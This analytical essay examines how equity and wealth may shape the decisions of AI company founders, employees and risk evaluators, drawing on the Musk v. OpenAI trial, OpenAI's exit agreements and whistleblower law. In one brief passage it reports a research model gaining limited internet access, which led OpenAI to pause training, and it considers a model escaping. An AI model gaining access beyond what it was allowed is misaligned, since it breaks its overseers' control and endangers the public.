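There are too few founders to study in this way, so the evidence comes from individual decisions and the reasons founders gave for them. It is most detailed for OpenAI because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Three weeks of testimony revealed emails, business dealings and a personal journal that outsiders would normally never see.

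### Brockman's billion dollars

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2017 they were convinced that it needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted to control the new company, the others wouldn't agree, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI set up the for-profit arm a year later. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves.

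Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion. He had invested no money of his own, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) reports that he also admitted he had never made a $100,000 donation he promised in a 2015 email.

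Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then read from the journal Brockman kept in 2017, while the founders were arguing about the for-profit arm. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman had written. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives the sentences just before it, in which he called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the leader he would pick. (Sherwood dates the entry to August 2018, but Musk had left the board by then, so the 2017 date in other reports is more likely to be right.)

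According to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*, Brockman explained that he had been choosing between accepting Musk's terms and starting a company without him. He said that if he could reach a billion dollars, he would feel he was "good" and wouldn't care which option he took. He added that he had really been asking which one would make him happy to get up and do the work every day.

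Molo asked why, in that case, Brockman had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit, whose interests he had a legal duty to serve. Brockman answered that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI's value through "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left, and that they had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history. OpenAI put the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion that day, so another $29 billion would have increased it by roughly 15%. Molo repeated the question several times, and the judge remarked that Brockman "hasn't really answered" it. According to Sherwood News, Brockman eventually said that he had asked Altman how to donate and that Altman had promised to get back to him.

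Brockman's journal is better evidence than an interview because he wrote it for himself. It shows that he was thinking about his own fortune while he considered how to structure OpenAI, but not that money determined his decision. OpenAI also complains in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk's side cherry-picked the entries. Brockman may have treated a billion dollars as a minimum, so that once both options offered it, he could choose between them on other grounds.

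Brockman might well have made $1 billion under Musk's terms. He and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, had proposed a split that gave Musk a bare majority and the two of them 11% each, according to Local News Matters. An 11% stake would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. It therefore isn't clear that Brockman chose the more lucrative option when he turned Musk down.

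Altman and Musk remember the break differently, though their accounts could both be true. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman was "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for complete control. When the others asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that the others had gone back on an agreement and really wanted "as much shareholder ownership as possible".

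Later events allow a rough check of Brockman's remark about a billion dollars being enough. His $30 billion stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion. A stake of that percentage was worth $1 billion when OpenAI was worth about $28 billion, close to its valuation in early 2023. If a billion was enough for him, his own fortune should have stopped influencing his decisions around then, well before OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025. A sceptic could fairly reply that people's idea of "enough" grows with their wealth, and that Brockman kept the other $29 billion. But shares also bring influence and standing, and keeping them costs nothing.

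Other testimony raised a plainer conflict of interest. Brockman owned stakes in the chip maker Cerebras and the computing provider CoreWeave while OpenAI made deals with both, and he took part in the discussions. He said he believed he had disclosed the stakes to a board member, Shivon Zilis. He also owned part of the family office that manages Altman's investments. In an email quoted by The American Bazaar, the head of Musk's family office warned that the arrangement could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". These interests could have influenced which supplier OpenAI chose, or whose side Brockman took in a dispute, without changing his view of how dangerous AI is.

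### What the court decided

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and they concluded that he had known about the conduct for longer than that. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

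The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. If they had found that Musk sued in time, they and then the judge would have considered whether the founders broke promises to him to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026). The judge's main comment on the merits came in January, when she let the charitable trust claim go to trial although she thought the evidence was unclear, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports.

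Both sides exaggerated the result. OpenAI's lawyer said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts", but the jury made no finding about them. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had without question enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", but no court has decided whether they did.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. In July, Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims concern competition between companies and would probably reveal little about the founders' motives.

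Even a ruling on the merits might not have revealed much about whether money influenced the founders' decisions. A founder can end up with money that should have gone to a charity even if she would have made the same decisions without a financial stake. She can also let money influence her without breaking a promise to anyone. The court also had no reason to consider whether Altman's and Brockman's stakes had made them more willing to risk a catastrophe.

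### A chief executive without shares

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, but owns no shares in it directly, which makes him the obvious test case. In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. He now thinks it was a mistake not to take shares, because it destroyed trust. He said most people don't think about the world that way (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

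Altman's point about trust makes some sense. People who see a founder with $20 billion in shares think they know what she wants, but when a chief executive turns down a fortune, they may suspect that he wants something else, and they can't easily tell what. The interviewer asked Altman whether he wanted power. Altman said that "would be closer to true". He said he did the job because it was the most interesting and most impactful in the world, and because he wanted to leave a mark. He also said he used to be very motivated by money, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted.

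OpenAI has considered giving Altman shares. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the company was discussing a 7% stake, worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under negotiation. Undiluted, that stake would have been worth about $60 billion by the time of the trial. Altman told staff that there were no current plans to give him a giant stake, and board chair Bret Taylor said the directors had discussed giving him equity but had not settled on a figure. Altman received no equity in the October 2025 restructuring.

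OpenAI has competed as hard as any of its rivals under Altman, who would gain almost nothing directly from a higher share price. A founder evidently doesn't need a large shareholding to compete hard. Shares may still matter, because Altman was already rich and the people around him did have shares. If he had wanted to slow down, he would have had to persuade Brockman, thousands of employees and investors who had put in billions.

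Altman also has other investments that depend on AI. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman has a stake: Cerebras, the payments company Stripe, and Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman has a significant stake in Helion and chaired its board until recently. AI data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, so a successful Helion would be worth more if the industry kept growing.

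An investment like this affects the threshold for proceeding differently from shares in one AI company. In the earlier example, a rival that would probably proceed anyway raised a person's threshold from 16.7% to 52.4%, because her private gain depended on going first. If she instead profited by selling electricity to whichever company built the system, her threshold would stay at 16.7%, because she would gain the same amount no matter who went first. Altman's stake in Helion therefore gives him a reason to want AI to grow but less reason to race, unless Helion's success depends on OpenAI in particular.

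The desire for a place in history may have the opposite effect. The private gain b in the threshold formula doesn't have to be money, so it can include being remembered. A founder who wants credit for being first risks losing it whenever a rival might go ahead. This desire may also be harder to satisfy than the desire for money. Jones's argument that rich people should be cautious about gambling on AI depends on extra money being worth less and less to them, and there's no obvious reason why this should also be true of fame or influence. An ambitious chief executive with no shares could therefore have a higher threshold than a modest one with $20 billion.

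### Two decisions about going public

Altman and Anthropic's founders made different decisions about going public in the autumn of 2026. On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list that year. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, notes that this was the first on-the-record confirmation. That same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, prompting calls for a slower race. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

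Sam Altman, who has no shares in OpenAI, delayed its listing, while the founders with nearly $20 billion each did not delay theirs. This fits the idea that money drove the decisions, but *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) shows that OpenAI had for months been expected to list in 2027. The finance chief had told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner. Altman was then reported in June to have turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Stan notes that this doesn't make the safety explanation untrue, but it is hard to credit safety with a delay that was already expected.

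A shareholder who cared only about money might also have favored waiting to list. If OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion to $1 trillion by the time it listed, Brockman's stake would gain more than $5 billion. OpenAI also had less need to list so that employees could sell shares, since it had just arranged to buy back about $7 billion worth from them. It had filed confidentially for a listing in June, so it could still list later.

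Anthropic had commercial reasons to go ahead with the listing. Training and running AI models is expensive, and a company that lists first can raise money from investors before its closest rival does. Demand was also strong, and the offer price was 41% above the price in the spring's private round. A board with no financial interest might have chosen to list at the same time.

Anthropic's seven founders sold just under $2 billion of their own shares in its $81 billion offering, about 2.4% of the total. Investors had been eager to buy the company's shares in private sales, so the founders could probably have raised that much without a listing. A wish to cash out therefore doesn't explain the timing well, though they may have wanted to make their remaining shares more valuable.

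Altman's lack of shares may matter more after OpenAI goes public. In the Vanity Fair interview, he said OpenAI would put its mission first even if the share price suffered: "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot". A 30% fall would cost Brockman about $9 billion and Altman almost nothing, at least directly. The promise is therefore easier for Altman to keep, but he will need the cooperation of colleagues who would lose money if the price fell.

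### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also paused some of its most important work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

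These are the clearest cases of an AI company acting against its short-term interest. OpenAI lost chip time it could have used for training, and its competitors kept working. If the eleven-day pause permanently reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, it cost Brockman about $300 million. The actual effect is unknown and may have been much smaller, because customers could keep using the existing models.

Shareholders also stood to gain from the September pause. If a model had escaped and done visible damage, customers and regulators would have known OpenAI was responsible, and the shares might have fallen far more than 1%. A pause over a danger that would be hard to trace to OpenAI, or one long enough to let a rival take the lead, would be better evidence of the founders' priorities.

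It would also help to know who wanted the pauses and who resisted them. Minutes of a disagreement between Altman and Brockman would be informative because Altman had little money at stake and Brockman had a great deal. Altman might still have objected to a pause for the sake of his place in history, though.

### What Musk's pay rewards

The link between money and scale is most explicit in Musk's pay. In November 2025 shareholders of Tesla, his car company, approved an award of up to about 424 million shares in twelve parts. To earn each part, he must raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet one operational goal. Eight of the goals are levels of profit, and a ninth is 20 million vehicles delivered. The other three depend on AI: 10 million subscriptions to self-driving software, a million humanoid robots delivered and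 a million self-driving taxis in service.

Targets like these can distort decisions more than ordinary shares do. If Tesla had delivered 990,000 robots and met the other conditions for the next part of the award, then discovered a safety fault, an ordinary shareholder would compare the cost of a delay with the cost of a recall. Musk would also stand to gain roughly 1% of the company by delivering another 10,000 robots. His SpaceX grant for data centres in space creates the same kind of incentive.

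It isn't clear that the awards have changed anything Musk does, though. He wanted to colonise Mars long before SpaceX offered to pay him for it, and the boards of SpaceX and Tesla seem to have written his existing ambitions into his contracts. He argued for the Tesla award largely on the basis of voting power. On a call with investors in October 2025, he asked whether he would have a strong influence over a "robot army" if he built one, and said he worried that shareholders might otherwise remove him.

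At the OpenAI trial, Musk testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and he agreed that this applied to his own company, xAI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and an expert witness for Musk, testified that the enormous economic value of human-level AI could make safety "a secondary consideration" for companies trying to build it first. When a lawyer asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing such a system, Russell said they would. Musk therefore seems to have founded a for-profit AI company knowing about at least some of the danger, and his choice can be explained without motivated reasoning.

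### When every motive points the same way

Most founders can expect to become richer, more powerful and more famous by proceeding, and most also believe the world is better off if their own company leads. It is therefore very hard to tell from a decision to proceed which of these reasons mattered.

A founder's decisions to go ahead with new models are weak evidence of her motives, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose founders who care mainly about money go ahead with 95% of new models, and those who care mainly about their mission go ahead with 90%. An observer who initially thinks a founder is equally likely to be either type, and then sees her go ahead ten times in a row, should estimate only a 63% chance that she cares mainly about money. Decisions to hold back can be more informative. If money-motivated founders would agree to a certain costly pause 10% of the time and mission-motivated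 founders 50%, a single pause would then lower the estimate to 26%. But if money-motivated founders would agree 30% of the time, because they wanted to avoid a scandal, the estimate would fall only to 51%, close to the original 50%.

Cases where a founder had to choose between money and control are more useful. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were prepared to let Musk own more than half of the new company, and the negotiations broke down at least partly over how much power he would have. Altman has run OpenAI for years without the shares that could have made him one of the richest people in the world. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but they have not promised to give up their votes.

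In these few cases, the founders guarded control more closely than money. But control also protects a fortune, and Altman might have cared more about shares if he had been poor. Brockman's journal shows that a founder can want both. Still, if control matters this much to founders, taking away their shares would leave them with a strong personal reason to proceed.

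## Can equity keep staff loyal or silent?

Few employees can decide whether an AI company trains or releases a model, but employees can threaten to leave together or tell outsiders what they know. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave just as they were about to sell shares worth millions of dollars. Until May 2024, OpenAI used employees' shares to discourage them from criticising the company.

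### Five days in November 2023

In October 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was negotiating a tender offer at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its valuation in April. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, while the offer was still open. It was due to close in early December. The buyers, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, had not wired any money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back.

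Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, testified at the 2026 trial that the events leading to his dismissal began when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, came to her with serious concerns. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that she described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, rather than a single act. In 2023, the board told staff and the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid. It also removed Greg Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft then offered jobs to both men and to anyone who wanted to follow them.

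By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). The number eventually passed 750, or about 97%. Some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to pressure the directors (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that the board was at first willing to test whether staff would really leave. But Altman was back within five days. The tender offer then went ahead at an $86 billion valuation, and staff had until 5 January to take part, according to HRKatha.

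Employees had a lot to lose if Altman stayed away. If OpenAI's value had fallen only to its April level, $3 million of equity would have shrunk to about $1 million, with no obvious buyer. Carrying out their threat to leave would have been expensive too. CNBC (2024) reported that in at least two of OpenAI's first three tender offers, a current employee could sell up to $10 million of equity and a former employee only $2 million, and that former staff typically had to wait months longer to sell.

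### Why did nearly everyone sign?

On the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, Toner said that people inside the company thought OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned at once. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, she said, while others loved their team, didn't want to lose their job or cared about the work. She also said many were scared to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner had lost the fight, so she had reason to play down how much people liked him, but she didn't say money was their only motive.

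Some current and former employees later told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff. Best of AI's summary of the report lists the millions of dollars in equity as a significant factor. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but staff doubted that it would replace their equity. They also thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and some had felt pressure to sign.

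The tender offer gave almost everyone a reason to want Altman back, but much less reason to sign the letter, because one more name hardly mattered once 700 people had signed. If another signature raised the chance of his return by 0.1 percentage points, an employee with $3 million at stake gained an expected $3,000 by signing. She probably worried more about being one of the few people in the office who hadn't signed.

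Recent hires also signed. OpenAI had about 375 employees at the start of 2023, so roughly half of the staff had joined that year and probably had little or no vested equity to sell. They did have unvested equity and well-paid jobs to protect, but if the tender offer had been the main reason for signing, more of them would probably have held back.

The board's behaviour gave even staff without shares a reason to sign the letter. It never explained the dismissal in any detail, and it replaced its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, within days. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That would alarm anyone who worked there, though it may be a defensible reading of OpenAI's charter.

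Signing the letter didn't necessarily mean a person thought the board was wrong about Altman. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documents behind the decision, yet both signed. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. In an earlier deposition, he said he had not expected staff to cheer the dismissal or to feel strongly about it.

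Money probably explains some of the staff's alarm and much of their haste, since the sale was due to close within weeks. Fear of collapse and distrust of the board better explain why almost all of them signed the letter. Whatever the staff's motives, the independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not uphold that decision against a workforce that held a great deal of equity. Staff could use the same pressure to stop a board from halting a dangerous model.

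### The price of leaving quietly

An employee who loses her job for raising an alarm normally forfeits only her unvested stock. OpenAI's exit terms also put her vested equity at risk. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, and Vox published the paperwork a few days later.

A departing employee received a letter telling her that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units, OpenAI's form of equity at the time. The General Release (OpenAI, 2024) contained these terms:

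| Paragraph | What the employee accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps her vested units in return for signing |
| 5 | She may still give information to government agencies, but gives up any money they recover on her behalf |
| 6 | She drops existing claims against OpenAI, including claims about whistleblowing, as far as the law allows |
| 10 | She keeps the terms secret forever, except from her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
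| 11 | If OpenAI proves a breach, it can take back her equity and recover its legal costs |
| 14 | She makes no disparaging statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date |
| 20 | A private arbitrator, not a court, settles disputes, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees |

Companies often pay departing staff extra for signing such an agreement, but OpenAI offered them only what they had already earned. The secrecy clause also meant that anyone who signed could not explain why they never criticised the company.

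OpenAI put pressure on people who hesitated. Vox found two cases in which the documents expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another week, a company representative refused. OpenAI told another that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people gave in, but one former employee hired a lawyer and still refused. The company then stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead said he would not be able to take part in future tender offers.

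For someone who owns shares in a private company, that threat is nearly as bad as confiscation. A person with $5 million of OpenAI equity who could never join a sale would have had no way to turn it into cash unless the company went public or was acquired. OpenAI could therefore promise never to take back vested equity and still make it almost worthless to its owner for years. The founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity gave OpenAI sole discretion over who could sell, and let it cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

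Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. But Vox found that he had signed those founding documents in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon himself had signed the exit letter. Perhaps neither man had read the relevant lines closely, but the employees who sent the letters and refused extensions knew what they were doing.

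Terms like these also make a departing employee's silence less informative. Suppose 20% of departing employees have a serious safety concern, and half of those would speak publicly if they were free to. If a particular employee then leaves and says nothing, the probability that he has a concern falls from 20% to about 11%. If the exit terms reduce the share of worried employees who speak to one in twenty, his silence lowers the probability only to about 19%. The public therefore loses most of the reassurance it could have taken from the many people who leave without complaint.

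### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. When simeon_c, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested that funders of AI safety work should compensate him, Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was probably about 85% of his family's net worth, which left them with the other 15%. The New York Times put the equity at about $1.7 million. If each halving of wealth hurts equally (logarithmic utility), losing 85% was as large a sacrifice as a founder's fortune falling from $20 billion to $3 billion.

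Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He had given up most of what his family owned to keep this freedom, which was fairly narrow because the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still barred him from revealing the company's secrets.

Piper's first article described his refusal to sign, and within a week OpenAI had changed the policy for everyone. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, so he did not lose his equity. He had still taken a substantial risk, since he could not have known in April that OpenAI would back down.

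In June Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter in which current and former AI company staff asked for the right to warn the public. They wanted companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns, and not to retaliate by withholding vested financial benefits. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo alleged little specific wrongdoing. His one concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Either the signatories had nothing worse to report, or their remaining confidentiality agreements prevented them from reporting it.

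### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee (CNBC, 2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees.

OpenAI still controlled share sales. CNBC's Hayden Field reported on this in June, and OpenAI changed the rules later that month. Under the new policy, described in CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and people who had gone to work for competitors could take part. OpenAI also gave up its power to force anyone to sell back their equity at what it considered fair market value.

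OpenAI still serves current employees first when people want to sell more shares than investors want to buy. For example, if investors wanted $1 billion of shares, current staff offered $900 million and former staff offered $400 million, former staff could sell only a quarter of what they offered. OpenAI had also run rounds in which current employees could donate equity to charity and save tax, but the new document didn't specify whether former staff could take part.

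OpenAI seems to have kept its promise on access to share sales. Around 400 current and former employees were due to sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024, at $210 a share (Goldman, 2024). The $7 billion buyback of August 2026 was also open to both groups, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also contained non-disparagement terms, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it. Someone who refuses a severance agreement gives up a new payment, whereas people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity that had already vested.

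### Do companies use options to buy silence?

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied a larger sample, 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 public companies over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They asked whether companies that falsify their accounts give ordinary employees more stock options. False accounts usually push up the share price, so an employee with options gains as long as nobody finds out.

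The study found that companies granted more options to ordinary staff while they were misreporting than similar companies did, and more than they themselves did at other times. Fortune (2017) puts the increase at 14%. The raw averages differed by more. From the start of the misreporting until its discovery, these companies granted ordinary staff options equal to 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. The study suggests that management may have been trying to discourage employees from whistleblowing, a theory that Posner (2016) concedes may sound cynical.

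In his published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Bribing thousands of employees is odd when only a few people in the finance department know about the fraud. A company with inflated profits may also grant more options simply because it is hiring quickly or short of cash. And the sample contains only companies that shareholders eventually sued, so it leaves out frauds that stayed hidden because everyone kept quiet.

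Options might also encourage staff to take part in wrongdoing. *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis‐Western, 2019) found that increases in ordinary employees' options were associated with more earnings manipulation. But *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that a shareholder should want to stop a fraud before it grows. That argument is stronger for an employee who must hold her shares for years than for one who can sell next month.

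AI companies give equity to nearly every employee from the day they join, so a grant is not a sign that the company has something to hide. The study is still relevant because the employee's incentive is much the same whatever the company intended. However, accounting fraud is illegal, and someone who reports it can point to the false number. An AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous may have only a judgment that her colleagues dispute, and may not be accusing anyone of breaking the law. Fewer people would probably speak up in her position even if they owned no shares.

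### Those who left or spoke anyway

Equity didn't stop a wave of departures from OpenAI. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. They included Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others may have left for reasons other than safety, and some moved to other AI companies, where they could expect new grants of equity.

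In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to accept a brief supporting Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's restructuring (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, said in a sworn statement that the exit agreements had convinced him that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff, according to The Decoder. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. Markov had moved to Anthropic by then, so he may have risked less by criticising OpenAI than a current employee would have, and his criticism may even have helped his new employer.

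The departures continued in 2026. In February Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company over safety in September, about two months before it listed its shares, so any unvested equity he gave up would have been close to becoming saleable. In November, employees who still had their jobs and most of their shares to lose told a reporter of their fears, but they generally spoke anonymously.

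Equity influences employees much less once they have left. An employee who resigns loses her unvested equity whether or not she then criticises the company. Now that OpenAI has promised not to take away vested equity, its former employees lose little more by speaking out. If a former employee holds $5 million of shares and her interview lowers the price by 0.01%, she loses $500.

Equity doesn't always keep people from leaving, either. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho had just started his own company when he told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to them. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. None of these cases shows how many people stayed silent because of their equity, since employees who decide to keep quiet rarely discuss it in interviews.

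### What the law protects

The most specific American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or using contracts to prevent such reports. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

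These rules apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, so it wouldn't cover the public criticism of OpenAI that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to make.

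SB 53 also has no specific provision on lost equity. It provides for court orders and for the legal fees of employees who win. If a company dismisses an employee a month before her shares vest, a quick order that keeps her in her job until then could matter a great deal to her.

Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company may not retaliate against staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who wins a retaliation claim is entitled to all relief needed to make her whole, which is broad enough to include lost stock. But the law would help a worried safety researcher only if she reasonably believed that the company was misleading its investors about the danger. OpenAI's staff don't yet have this protection because the company is still private. But federal securities rules bar any company,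 public or private, from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements did so.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current and former workers, requires full compensation for the damage they suffer, and doesn't let employers remove these rights by contract. Compensation could therefore include lost equity, though national courts would have to decide how to value it.

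The main US federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 but which has not become law. It would protect current and former staff of any AI company who report safety or security dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also invalidate agreements that waive these rights or require private arbitration of such disputes. An employee who won a case could get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses.

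The value of that remedy would depend on whether courts counted equity. Suppose an engineer with a salary of $400,000 and $20 million of unvested stock loses her job and wins her case 18 months later. Twice her lost salary is $1.2 million, or 6% of the value of the stock. If the court also restored the stock, she would lose almost nothing by speaking out. But all of these laws deal with retaliation, and an employee who resigns in protest, as Coxon did, generally forfeits her unvested equity under the ordinary terms of her contract.

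## Should the people who judge a model's safety hold shares in its maker?

AI companies generally pay the people who test their models for danger partly in equity, as they do other staff. These risk evaluators judge whether a model is safe to train, use or release, and their shares will probably lose value if they decide it isn't. Adam Scholl called this an extreme conflict of interest in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), and proposed that companies pay evaluators in cash instead.

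Paying safety evaluators in cash instead of shares would remove two financial penalties for warning about a model. An evaluator with $10 million in shares, roughly the median holding at Anthropic, loses $3 million if her warning cuts the share price by 30%. She may also lose her job and, with it, her unvested stock, which is usually the greater danger for an ordinary employee. An evaluator who has only ever been paid in cash has no shares to lose in either case. But she still depends on her salary and reports to a manager, so cash pay reduces the conflict of interest without ending it.

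### When a warning costs money

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, answered Scholl with the strongest objection he knew of, though he did not endorse it. An employee who asks for a halt that will cost her millions shows her colleagues that she isn't doing it lightly. Colleagues who hold the same shares may also see her as one of their own rather than an opponent, and so accept an expensive decision from her more readily.

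A made-up example shows what a company might gain and lose by giving its evaluators shares. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 30% of the safe ones, because a false alarm does her little harm. An evaluator with shares warns only when she is very sure, so she flags 50% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Evaluator on cash | Evaluator with shares |
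|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models she warns about | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if she warns | 43% | 71% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous if she doesn't | 3% | 12% |

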